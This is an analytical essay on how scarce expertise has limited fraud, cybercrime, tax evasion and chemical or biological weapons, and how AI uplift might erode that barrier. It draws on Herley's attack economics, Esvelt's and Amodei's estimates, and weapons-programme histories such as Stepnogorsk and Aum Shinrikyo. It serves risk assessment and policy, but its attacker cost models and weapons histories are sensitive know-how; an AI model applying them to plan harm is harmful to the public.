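# Scarce Expertise as a Barrier to Harm, and What AI Does to It

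## What it means for scarce expertise to act as a barrier

Some harmful acts, such as breaking into a well-defended computer, hiding income behind a chain of companies or making a nerve agent, take knowledge that most people lack, and most of those who have it don't want to use it that way. The *expertise barrier* is the limit on harm that exists because few people have the necessary skill or are willing to lend it. In several fields it reduced harm for decades, although no law or policy listed it as a safeguard. AI systems that can explain a skill, or exercise it on request, may weaken this barrier, so researchers now want to know how much harm it was preventing.

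Software security is a recent example. An *exploit* is code or a technique that turns a software flaw into unauthorised access or control. Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026) argue in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that exploits stayed rare partly because of good engineering and partly because of "a scarcity of elite attention". The best researchers worked on web browsers, where exploits pay well and carry prestige. They mostly ignored the routers, printers and databases in every regional bank and hospital chain, even though a criminal who broke into one could collect a ransom. No regulation kept researchers away from these systems, but companies assumed this neglect would continue when they estimated their risk.

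### Latent structural constraints

The legal scholar Harry Surden named this sort of protection in a 2007 essay, *Structural Rights in Privacy*. He starts from four things that restrain conduct: law, markets, social norms and "structure", meaning the physical and technical state of the world. All four work by placing a burden on some act. A structural constraint is explicit when somebody built it for the purpose, like a fence or an encryption algorithm. A *latent structural constraint* is a burden that restrains conduct as a law would, though nobody enacted or designed it and it is only a by-product of how things happen to be.

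He illustrates this with public court records, which can contain social security numbers and financial details. When the records were only on paper, anyone looking for those details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through possibly thousands of pages. A determined person could do this to one victim, but doing it to everybody took far too much work. That effort gave people an anonymity that no statute had granted them, and searchable court websites removed much of it.

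Law mostly works after the fact. On the standard economic account, which Surden adopts, a would-be offender compares the gain from an offence with

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of conviction × size of the sanction

and goes ahead if the gain is larger. Structure works beforehand. Any driver can break a speed limit, but a car with a built-in cap of 100 miles an hour can't do 110, and no police officer has to notice anything. The cap is the stronger restraint for as long as it holds. Its weakness is that it consists of nothing except the obstacle, so whatever removes the obstacle removes the whole protection, unless a law or a norm happens to stand behind it.

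Surden argues that policymakers overlook these constraints because, when something already prevents unwanted conduct, people have little reason to find out what it is. We therefore can't infer much from the absence of a law. Legislators may have decided to leave an interest unprotected, or the question may never have come up because the conduct was too difficult.

He describes the loss of such constraints as sometimes sudden and sometimes gradual, and both can be right. An act may become slightly easier and less expensive every year while hardly anyone commits it, until many people find it worth doing. One of his examples in 2007 was the expense of sequencing a person's DNA without permission, which he called a rather fragile protection. Sequencing has since become available by mail order.

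Surden proposes three questions about any new technology: which cost it reduces, what unwanted conduct that cost currently holds back, and what else could hold back that conduct without blocking good uses. Protecting good uses matters because latent constraints block harmless and useful conduct along with the bad. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on what AI agents could do for computer security, lists scarce expertise among five obstacles that have held defenders back, because too few people know how to find vulnerabilities (the flaws that exploits use) to meet the demand. The hospital's printer, for example, was spared from attack because expertise was scarce, but for the same reason nobody competent was checking it.

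Expertise only partly fits this scheme. Surden treats structural constraints as close to binary, either working or gone, but skill comes in degrees, and a shortage of it never stops everyone. Some of the barrier also isn't structural in his sense. Markets set what an expert charges, and whether she agrees to help depends on norms and her fear of the law. This matters for policy because an AI system could make the skill abundant without changing those norms and laws, which would then influence fewer people.

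### Five ways in which scarcity limits harm

Someone who wants to cause harm but lacks the skill can pay an expert, persuade one to help, learn the skill, or try without it. Each option has its own obstacle, and most of these obstacles exist because few people have the skill. Scarcity limits harm in five ways, and each needs a different measurement.

The number of holders seems the easiest to measure, since it is in principle a headcount, but the total depends on how much expertise someone needs to be counted. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei sets a high bar for biological weapons, picturing a particularly resourceful person with a doctorate in molecular biology. Including everyone with some laboratory training would make the pool many times larger, but nobody knows how many of those people could make such a weapon.

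Price is another measure of scarcity, and it should include the cost of finding an expert as well as paying one. Wages, professional fees and black-market listings all record it. But lawful employers bid for the same people, so a high price may only reflect their demand and doesn't by itself show that criminals went without experts.

The natural measure of learning time is the hours or years before a trainee can do the task unaided, but long training may also limit who acquires the ability. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. People who get through a long scientific training tend to be disciplined, with promising careers and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the discipline to acquire the means. He fears that AI breaks this link by giving the loner the expert's ability.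 He concedes exceptions such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years; the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

The argument is plausible, but a handful of famous cases is weak evidence for it. Massacres are hardly ever committed by virologists, or by plumbers. When an event is this rare in every group, we can't tell from its rarity among skilled people whether ability or malice was lacking, and the two explanations lead to opposite predictions about what happens once ability becomes easy to acquire.

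An expert may also refuse a request or report it to the authorities. Legal scholars use the word *gatekeeper* for a professional whose help a wrongdoer needs and who can do either of these things. This barrier can be measured by the share of improper requests that experts refuse or report. That share is hard to find out, because a client who is refused leaves quietly and tries another expert.

Finally, people who attempt harm without the necessary skill often fail. The failure rate among untrained people is what controlled trials can measure most directly, at least for harmless stand-in tasks. A failed attempt gives further protection when it exposes the person who made it.

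A formal model can combine the five into a single expected cost and compare it with the offender's gain. It is still useful to keep them separate, because a technology can change one without changing the others. An AI tutor shortens the training but doesn't make a human expert cheaper to hire. An AI agent that does the whole job makes the training unnecessary, and much then depends on whether the agent refuses.

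### Knowledge, novices and uplift

How much of a skill AI can pass on depends partly on the kind of knowledge the skill requires. The usual definitions come from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear weapons design, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* repeats them. *Explicit knowledge* is information or instruction that someone can put into words or symbols, such as a protocol, a manual or a computer file, so others can store and copy it without meeting the author. *Tacit knowledge* is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People learn it by practice or by working beside someone who has it. Libraries and search engines have already removed part of the barrier to harms that need only explicit knowledge, but documents alone won't enable a beginner to cause a harm that needs a lot of tacit knowledge.

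The distinction also applies outside laboratories. One researcher whom the Ptaceks consulted in early 2026 expected AI agents to produce working exploits for nearly everything, but only as variations on well-documented themes. The researcher pointed out that much technique has never been written down, and that it remained to be seen whether AI could reproduce it. The Ptaceks reply in their post that most exploit development isn't new science, and that in fifteen years of paid work the findings with the greatest impact tended to be the boring ones. If that is right, the need for tacit knowledge is a barrier mainly to the most sophisticated exploits, while most of the damage comes from simpler ones.

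A *novice* is a person without training in the task under study. Two studies may use the term for different people, such as a biology undergraduate in one and an office worker in the other, so readers need to check each trial's definition before comparing results.

*Uplift* means how much better people do with AI than with a stated alternative. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines the harmful kind as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains from a model over the open documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. In a trial with a yes-or-no outcome,

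uplift = success rate with AI − success rate with the alternative.

An AI's measured uplift depends as much on what it is compared with as on the AI itself. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 in 100 novices succeed with no help, 10 with the internet, and 15 with both the internet and AI. The uplift from AI is then 5 percentage points over the internet alone. Comparing against no help gives 13 points, but 8 of those come from the internet. The 5-point uplift could also be accurately reported as "50% more successes", which sounds much worse. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, this ratio is undefined, which is a problem for the hardest tasks, where it would be most useful.

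### Four kinds of harm

The obstacles differ a good deal between fraud, evasion of tax and other rules, exploit development, and dangerous chemistry and biology. The table lists those that seem to have mattered most in each.

| Harm | Obstacles that mattered most | What the shortage looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Learning time, price | Convincing scams took know-how and many hours of work |
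| Regulatory evasion | Refusal, price | Complex schemes needed accountants, lawyers or dealers, who charge for their help and can decline |
| Exploit development | Few holders, price | The best researchers chased valuable targets and ignored ordinary equipment |
| Dangerous chemistry and biology | Learning time, failure | Written instructions did not replace practice at the bench |

These are judgements, and the one about fraud is the least certain. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), practitioners who fight online abuse said that this kind of harm used to take expertise and time, and that AI has made scams easier and cheaper. They also recalled that ready-made software toolkits had let in more scammers before generative AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of underground cybercrime communities, goes further, arguing that technical skill is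 of only marginal importance in today's cybercrime economy, however much participants prize it. It also finds that AI coding tools had so far done little to let novices in. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the practitioners were mostly worried about who would enter next, while the study examined who had already entered. But if the study is right about skill, much of ordinary cybercrime had little expertise barrier left for AI to remove, and the place to look for such a barrier in hacking is exploit development.

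### How unacknowledged was it?

People who study weapons have long acknowledged that scarce expertise is a barrier. Spinardi and MacKenzie were writing about tacit knowledge in bomb design in the 1990s. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), published in the CIA's journal, examines how essential such knowledge is to the spread of nuclear weapons. The old worry that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their services abroad also assumed that skilled people were a bottleneck, along with uranium and blueprints.

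Tax scholars have a literature on "frictions", which Osofsky's *Who's Naughty and Who's Nice?* (2013) describes as nontax costs that the law relies on to make tax planning more expensive. David Schizer's *Frictions as a constraint on tax planning* (2001) compares sections 1259 and 1260 of the US tax code, which use the same language against two kinds of tax-driven deals in derivatives. In theory, taxpayers could avoid either section by modestly changing the economics of the deal. In practice they commonly did so with section 1259 but rarely with section 1260, because avoiding section 1260 required a derivative that securities dealers could not supply. Schizer concluded that the law doesn't have to block a deal that a friction already blocks.

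That is Surden's idea, published six years earlier and with a better test case. But a dealer who can't supply a product is a different obstacle from a shortage of clever or compliant advisers. In Osofsky's opening example, an accounting firm brings the company a ready-made scheme, and the business risk attached to it might stop the deal. This literature also deals mainly with planning that is at least arguably lawful, rather than outright evasion. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, came closer to the point about skill in an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, in which he treated loopholes as the flaws in a tax code, avoidance strategies as the exploits, and tax accountants and attorneys as the hackers. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he wrote that hacking of every kind had so far been a human activity, and that AI would change its speed, scale and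 scope.

Work on crime and fraud has occasionally named the barrier, usually in passing. *Going equipped* (Ekblom and Tilley, 2000) argued that situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by removing opportunities, paid too little attention to whether offenders had the resources to use those opportunities. In 2004, "capability" was added to a well-known model of fraud as a fourth element, alongside pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. More recently, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction* (2025), described loopholes that stay safe because few people know of them and using them takes skill. He listed this as one of many frictions that he calls "load bearing" and expects AI to remove.

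Many people noticed the barrier, then, but outside weapons policy nobody seems to have had the job of tracking it and planning for its loss. AI developers have lately taken on some of that job. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the point at which AI would enable a "non-subject matter expert" to produce and deploy one reliably. The matching threshold for hacking refers to a person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Both thresholds put an expertise barrier in writing, and both depend on "material uplift", an amount the framework doesn't define. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to watch for this kind of help, but according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* they test for it with different tasks and criteria, so their results can't be compared.

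## Theory: how cost and motive limited harm

To judge how much protection disappears when a skill becomes common, we need to explain why harm was rare while the skill was scarce. Two accounts are in wide use. The first is that cost holds back criminals who want money, because most of the attacks they could carry out would lose money. The second is that mass killing is rare because people with the ability hardly ever have the wish. The accounts rest on different assumptions, and wider access to expertise weakens them in different ways.

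### Attacks have to pay

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a Microsoft Research paper, Cormac Herley points out that security engineers' traditional model of an attack can't describe everyone's situation. The model has one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who keeps trying until he gets in, so Alice is safe only if she blocks every possible attack. But the Internet had about two billion users when Herley wrote. Even if two million of them had been criminals, a number equal to a third of the world's software developers, users would have outnumbered attackers a thousand to one. Most users also ignored most security advice and came to no harm, which is hard to explain if Mallory were targeting each of them.

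Herley's explanation is that a criminal who wants money has to make a profit. He must choose a target, attack successfully and then turn whatever he has gained access to into cash. The attack lasts as a business only if

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attack and C is the cost. The average includes all the attacks that fail, and C includes the cost of finding victims and of getting the money out. People often treat C as practically zero, since a criminal can copy software for nothing. Herley answers that if attacks were free, criminals would attack everyone continuously, and we would be asking why there is so little spam.

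Thieves can steal bank passwords in bulk, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. A thief therefore needs an accomplice to take the transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of accomplices, rather than of passwords, limits this kind of theft. An AI system that made passwords easier to steal would increase such theft only a little, because a shortage of technical skill wasn't what limited it.

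The formula has no separate term for expertise because C already includes its cost. How much expertise adds to the cost per target depends on how the criminal uses it. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to write a program. The fee adds $2 per target if the criminal attacks 10,000 targets, and two cents if he attacks a million. If the attack instead needs an hour of the expert's attention for every target, the cost per target never falls. Scarce expertise should therefore limit attacks that need personal attention much more than it limits attacks that software can repeat.

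### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

A *scalable attack* is one whose total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then for a scalable attack

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

so that doubling the number of targets costs very little extra. Mass phishing emails and self-spreading viruses are of this type. In a non-scalable attack the cost is proportional to N. Herley puts anything with per-target effort here, including emails written for one particular reader and any trick that requires standing near the victim's computer. Most kinds of attack are non-scalable, even though almost everything an ordinary user sees in the inbox is the scalable kind.

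An attacker who spends an hour on each victim and works 2,000 hours a year can approach 2,000 people, while a spammer can reach millions in a day. Herley told Threatpost in 2010, in *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, that "you attack everyone as often as possible" because the rewards of a scalable attack grow in line with its reach and the costs don't. But an attack on millions of people is impossible to hide, so it alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals.

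An attacker who spends effort on each person can reach only a few, so she has to gain more from each. According to Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, she needs targets who are worth well above the average and whom she can recognise from outside, and few people qualify. Many security weaknesses therefore go unused. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth.

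Ordinary users were therefore protected by the cost of the human labor needed to attack each one. This part of Herley's argument is the most vulnerable to AI, because language models can now do much of that work without human experts, as *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues.

### Finding one target in 10,000

Even a criminal with enough time has to choose whom to attack. Herley calls a target *viable* if the attack would succeed and bring in more than it cost. An attacker can't observe viability directly, only signs of it, such as a person's address or occupation, and takes a loss on every attempt against a target who turns out not to be viable.

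Let d be the share of the population that is viable, and T the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to break even. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then requires approximately that

P(sign | viable) ≥ (T/d) × P(sign | not viable)

In Herley's example, 1 person in 10,000 is viable and 1 attack in 20 must succeed. The required success rate divided by the share of viable people (T/d) is then 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500, so the attacker needs a sign that is 500 times more common among viable people than among everyone else.

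Counting heads shows why the number is so large. A city of a million people contains 100 viable targets. Suppose half of them show the sign, so the attacker finds 50. At one success in 20 he can afford 1,000 attempts, of which 950 fail. Only 950 of the other 999,900 people may show the sign, or about 1 in 1,050. If many more do, he loses money. (The exact ratio here is 526, since the formula is an approximation for small values of T and d.)

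Medical diagnosis gives a sense of how hard it is to identify likely victims. Herley cites figures for screening mammograms in which a positive result is about 14.5 times more common among women who have breast cancer than among those who don't. For the decision to remove an appendix, the equivalent ratio is 7.8. Doctors reached those ratios after decades of work, with millions of known cases to learn from. A criminal starts with no known cases and has to find some victims before he can learn what distinguishes them.

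As viable targets become rarer, good signs of viability also quickly become useless. Suppose certain signs make an attacker 90% sure of a target when 1 person in 100 is viable. If only 1 in 100,000 is viable, Bayes' theorem shows that the same signs leave him about 0.9% sure. Herley gives the figure as 0.09% because he uses an approximation that breaks down at probabilities as high as 90%, but his point still holds with the corrected figure.

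Scammers can save labour by getting unlikely victims to rule themselves out. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the absurd stories of West African fortunes serve this purpose. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply commits the scammer to a long correspondence. Most people find the story comical and don't reply, so the scammer can spend his time on the few who are likely to pay.

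### When the cost falls

The same paper gives the condition for attacking everyone without any selection at all. If G is the net gain from a viable target and C is the loss on any other, the attack pays when

d > C/(G + C)

With 1% of people viable, a success has to bring in 99 times what a failed attempt costs.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fraud requires a long personal conversation with each target, and 10 out of 10,000 people would hand over $2,000 each. Approaching all 10,000 brings in $20,000, or $2 per person. If a skilled talker's time costs $20 per person, the campaign costs $200,000 and loses $180,000, so nobody runs it. If software can hold the same conversations for $1 each, the campaign costs $10,000 and makes a profit of $10,000.

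| Cost per person approached | Total cost | Takings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $200,000 | $20,000 | loss of $180,000 |
| $3 | $30,000 | $20,000 | loss of $10,000 |
| $1 | $10,000 | $20,000 | profit of $10,000 |

Ten people now lose their money, although the public is no more gullible than before and the law hasn't changed. In the middle row, the cost falls from $20 to $3 and no crime results, so even a long period without a rise in crime figures is weak evidence that falling costs are harmless.

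When each approach costs less, the fraudster can also be less selective about his targets. If approaching one person costs $20, he has to succeed with 1 person in 100 to break even, so he needs to find signs that are about ten times more common among viable targets than among other people. If it costs $1, he can approach people at random.

The example makes the fraud look more profitable than it would be, because it changes only the cost. In practice, other fraudsters would target the same ten people, and banks would notice a campaign on this scale, so the first fraudster's profit is a poor guide to what fraudsters would earn a year later.

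### Where the profit model stops

Herley's model fits the observation that most people escape harm, but he built it to explain that observation, so the fit is only weak evidence for the model. His estimates of what crime can earn are also out of date. His paper mentions ransomware in one sentence, as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. Ransomware has since become a major criminal industry. Other attacks that seem unprofitable may also become profitable, even if no new expertise becomes available, because criminals may find a better way to collect money.

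A more basic limit, which Herley acknowledges, is that the model covers only attackers who want money. He leaves open which targets are most at risk from other attackers. In one case he discusses, attackers spent several hours breaking into the journalist Mat Honan's accounts, wiped several of his devices and took no money. Herley uses the case to show how hard it is to turn access into cash, but it also shows attackers spending that long on a single victim without seeking a profit.

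A terrorist doesn't measure his gain in dollars, and he may see no upper limit to it. An attack can still be too expensive for him or take longer than he is willing to wait, but there is no break-even point to calculate. Something else must explain why skilled people rarely carry out mass-casualty attacks, and the usual candidate is motive.

### From Joy to Amodei

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave an early and widely read version of the worry in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He wrote that twentieth-century nuclear weapons had required rare materials as well as secret information, and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large facilities. He expected the new technologies of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither rare materials nor large facilities: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of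 them." He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction and feared that it would empower "extreme individuals".

If Joy was right about materials and facilities, knowledge was the last barrier. He didn't claim that knowledgeable people were unusually peaceful, and his main example, Theodore Kaczynski, was a former mathematics professor whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski wasn't a molecular biologist. On this view, we were protected because the few skilled people who wanted to kill happened to have the wrong skills.

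Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in writings from 2022 and 2024 that there is little or no overlap between the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who would want to use one, according to the summary in *Dark Speculation* (2025). In his view, AI could give people who would want to use such a weapon the skills to make it.

In January 2026 Amodei went further, suggesting that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. The overlap can be small without this. If skilled people and malicious people are both very rare, few people will be both, even if skill and malice are unrelated. A negative correlation would be more worrying, because the people who gain the ability from AI would be more dangerous, on average, than those who already had it.

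Amodei acknowledges that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is a difficulty for his claim. He replies that this is a selection effect. If an attack takes great skill, everyone who succeeds at it is skilled, however rarely skilled people want to attack. This explains why there are educated people among those who carried out difficult attacks, but it would not explain why there are educated people among terrorists who failed or whose methods took little skill. He also makes a falsifiable prediction that once ability stops being the limit, a substantial number of less able people will start killing on a large scale, as they already do in school shootings.

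### Counting the capable and the willing

A small calculation shows why the size of the capable population worries people so much. Suppose 30,000 people could carry out some catastrophic act, and one person in a million wants to. Both the motive rate and the larger population below are invented. The expected number of people who are both capable and willing is

30,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.03

which means roughly a 3% chance that even one such person exists. If AI raises the number of capable people to 30 million, the expected number becomes 30, and it is practically certain that there are some.

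The figure of 30,000 comes from *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), in which Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, wrote that "perhaps 30,000 individuals with doctorates" could follow the simplest published protocols for making a virus in the laboratory. He extrapolated the number, and nobody tested whether these people could do the work. The United States had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years. Esvelt assumed that at least three times as many scientists in neighbouring fields had the same skills, which brings the total to 10,000. He also assumed that the United States trains about a third of all such scientists, which gives 30,000 worldwide.

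Eleven months earlier, in written testimony to the US Congress, Esvelt (2021) had put the number at over 5,000. He started from two million doctorates worldwide over 30 years, then assumed that one in 20 had training in growing mammalian cells and that one in 20 of those was practised enough. His two estimates differ sixfold purely because of the assumptions, and both leave out capable people without doctorates. Neither is a count of people who could cause a catastrophe. Esvelt stressed in 2022 that skill of this sort was not yet enough to start a new pandemic, because other knowledge was missing.

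The calculation so far gives everyone the same motive rate. Changing that shows how much depends on Amodei's correlation. These rates are again invented.

| Assumption | Willing among 30,000 experts | Willing among 30 million newly capable people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: 1 in a million | 0.03 | 30 |
| Experts less willing: 1 in 10 million, against 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 | 300 |
| Experts more willing: 1 in 100,000, against 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 3 |

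The expected number rises in every row, including the one where experts are a hundred times more willing than the public. It rises whenever the capable population grows by a larger factor than the motive rate falls, so the argument for concern doesn't depend on a negative correlation between ability and motive. The correlation affects the size of the increase, which ranges from tenfold to a hundred-thousandfold in this table.

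### Would the willing actually do it?

All of these calculations assume that anyone with the wish and the means to attack will do so. Amodei says the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen raised, is that bad actors may not be much inclined to use a model for biological attacks, even if it would be useful in principle. Such an attack might infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at anyone in particular. It could also take months, even with an AI giving instructions at each step, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

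He also gives evidence that murderers don't simply pick the deadliest method available. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shooting became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, but he sees no change in technology that would explain the shift. Killers seem to copy the methods other killers are using.

Amodei nevertheless finds this "very flimsy protection". A loner's motives can change for any reason or none. Ideological terrorists are often patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. And the wish to kill as many people as possible, even if it is rare, only has to lead to one attack. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people are able to carry one out, but he thinks the risk across millions of people over several years is serious.

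The reply about terrorists is the strongest part of the argument, but it wrongly combines the number of potential lone attackers with the persistence of organised groups. The frightening totals come from multiplying a small motive rate by millions of ordinary people, and the objection is right that most of them would be impatient. Patient, ideologically committed groups are far fewer, and some of them could already recruit or train specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting from AI, but their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can make more use of the same information.

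A catastrophe needs to happen only once, which is a good reason to take precautions even when the probability is low, but it isn't evidence of what the probability is. Amodei's point about copying is more unsettling than he makes it, since it implies that the motive rate isn't constant. A feasible method may go unused for decades because it is out of fashion, and then one notorious attack could bring imitators.

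### What has to be measured

Adding the missing steps to the calculation gives

expected successful attacks = capable people × share who are willing × share of those who persist × chance of success

and "capable" now means only that a person has some chance. Take the one-in-a-million rate again, and suppose that half of willing experts would persist and a third of those would succeed. The 30,000 experts then account for 0.005 expected successes. Suppose that among 30 million people with AI help only a tenth of the willing persist, and 3% of those succeed. They account for 0.09. The thousandfold increase has shrunk to about eighteenfold. If better AI raised the newcomers' success rate to a third, the figure would be 1. All of these inputs are made up, but they show that the success rate of untrained people matters as much as how many there are.

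*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates risk as the number of attacks per year, times the probability that an attack gets through every stage, times the harm it does. That probability is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. With five stages at 50% each, an attacker succeeds about 3% of the time. Making one stage certain raises that to about 6%, while raising all five to 80% gives about 33%. AI that helps somewhat at every stage can therefore raise the risk more than AI that completely solves one, although the paper notes that AI has less effect on some physical barriers in biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) reports a similar mathematical result from Sandberg and Nelson (2020), who assumed that actors' power follows a power law, with a few powerful actors and very many weak ones.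 They found that making several steps easier increases the possibility of success because it effectively shortens the chain.

Researchers can estimate some of these quantities. Trials with novices can indicate the chance of passing particular stages. For profit-seeking crime, prices roughly indicate the cost per target, and records of losses the gain. The share of viable victims is harder to estimate because criminals don't report their failed attempts.

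Willingness is the hardest factor to estimate. No trial can measure it, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives no value for the number of biological attacks or the harm from each. In *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Esvelt estimated a chance of between 0.5% and 3% a year that someone would release a virus that researchers had identified as capable of causing a pandemic. Divided among his 30,000 people, that is between one in six million and one in a million per person per year. He said the range was hard to judge because he knew of only one person in history, the Aum Shinrikyo cult's virologist Seiichi Endo, who would definitely do it if active today. Endo had the motive and graduate training, but by Amodei's account he lacked the expertise and resources to succeed.

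## Case histories: chemical and biological weapons programmes

A few governments and one religious cult have tried to make chemical or biological weapons and left enough testimony for researchers to work out what held them up. Lack of skill was the main obstacle in the biological programmes, even those that had money, equipment and written instructions. The evidence from the chemical programmes is harder to interpret.

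### Stepnogorsk

The clearest case is a Soviet anthrax weapon. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) uses it to show that documents achieve little on their own. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley teaches biodefence at George Mason University and has interviewed former weapons scientists from both the US and Soviet programmes.

A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to the Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff couldn't produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to their own plant then took three more years of experiments and tests. Getting the weapon into production took five years, which seems to include those three, and the result differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon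 had the same problem when its designers handed it to a separate factory.

This is good evidence because it rules out most of the other explanations. The plant had a superpower's support and didn't have to hide from the police, and the designers wanted it to succeed. But the three years of adaptation also show that the visitors didn't bring all the missing knowledge, because the staff had to develop some of it on their own equipment.

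Ouagrham-Gormley gives more examples in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview.

| Programme | What it started with | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Vector, a Soviet virology institute founded in the 1970s | Leading civilian virologists, trained by weapons scientists from another institute | About 5 years to learn the weapons work |
| United States, biological | Scientists from top universities, with no earlier weapons programme to learn from | About 20 years before they felt they knew their agents well enough |
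| United States, nuclear | Trained civilian physicists | 5 to 10 years to turn one into a weapons physicist |

The first two rows measure different things and rest on what participants remembered decades later, so the 15-year difference between them is not a reliable measure of the time experienced teachers save. In both rows, excellent civilian scientists needed years of further learning, which matters for any estimate that counts everyone with a relevant doctorate as capable.

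### Where the knowledge is kept

Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge consists of unwritten laboratory tips, which scientists can put into words when they work side by side. She also distinguishes three other stores of knowledge, none of which a list of tips would fully capture. People who think AI can supply tacit knowledge often picture it as just a set of tips.

*Personal* knowledge belongs to one individual and comes from years of practice. Its owner may not know they have it. The Hear This Idea interview gives an example from physics. Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire's quality that Western colleagues suspected them of inventing the results. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the scientists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. The sapphire hung from a greased thread, and the Soviets had used oil from their own skin instead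 of animal fat. Even after seeing the technique and knowing the result was possible, the British team needed about a year to match it.

*Communal* knowledge belongs to a team. No member has all of it, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. After 1991, Western governments paid Soviet weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they wouldn't sell their services abroad. Ouagrham-Gormley once favoured the payments, but she now thinks that at institutes where the important knowledge was communal, they helped to preserve it by keeping the teams together.

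*Organisational* knowledge lies in a workplace's habits, ways of reasoning and arrangement of work. Secret programmes are bad at building it. They separate their staff, so someone with a problem may not know that a colleague has solved it. They also promote people for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with trusted ones, and South Africa at one point put a dentist in charge of a facility in its biological programme.

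If she is right about the second and third kinds, counting capable individuals, as Esvelt did, is the wrong way to measure the expertise barrier, at least for weapons that take a team to make. There may be 30,000 people with a given skill but hardly any groups that could use it.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, is the standard example of a group outside government. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the main study of it, *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons*, published by the think tank CNAS. His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult (CNAS 2011).

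The cult wasn't short of people or money. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, puts the cult's membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995 and says it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. This doesn't fit well with Amodei's description of its virologist, Seiichi Endo, as lacking resources. Endo lacked the right experience. He had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before starting doctoral work in virology, but both agents the cult seriously pursued required skill with bacteria.

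The biological programme failed, and as far as anyone knows, it made no one ill. The cult began releasing material in 1990, gave up for a while, started again in 1992 and made further attempts in 1993. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of disease. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined. The cult probably never had a dangerous organism, and if it had obtained one, it would probably have failed at a later stage. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, had already drawn a similar lesson from the failure of such a rich and highly motivated group.

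The cult did much better with chemical weapons. It made sarin, a nerve agent, and used it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 to try to kill the judges in a case against it. The judges survived, but eight people in a nearby apartment building died. The Tokyo attack the next year killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*, an account of Danzig's findings (later counts give 14 dead). The cult never learned to spread its weapons with any precision. It also made small amounts of other chemical agents, but only sarin hurt large numbers of people.

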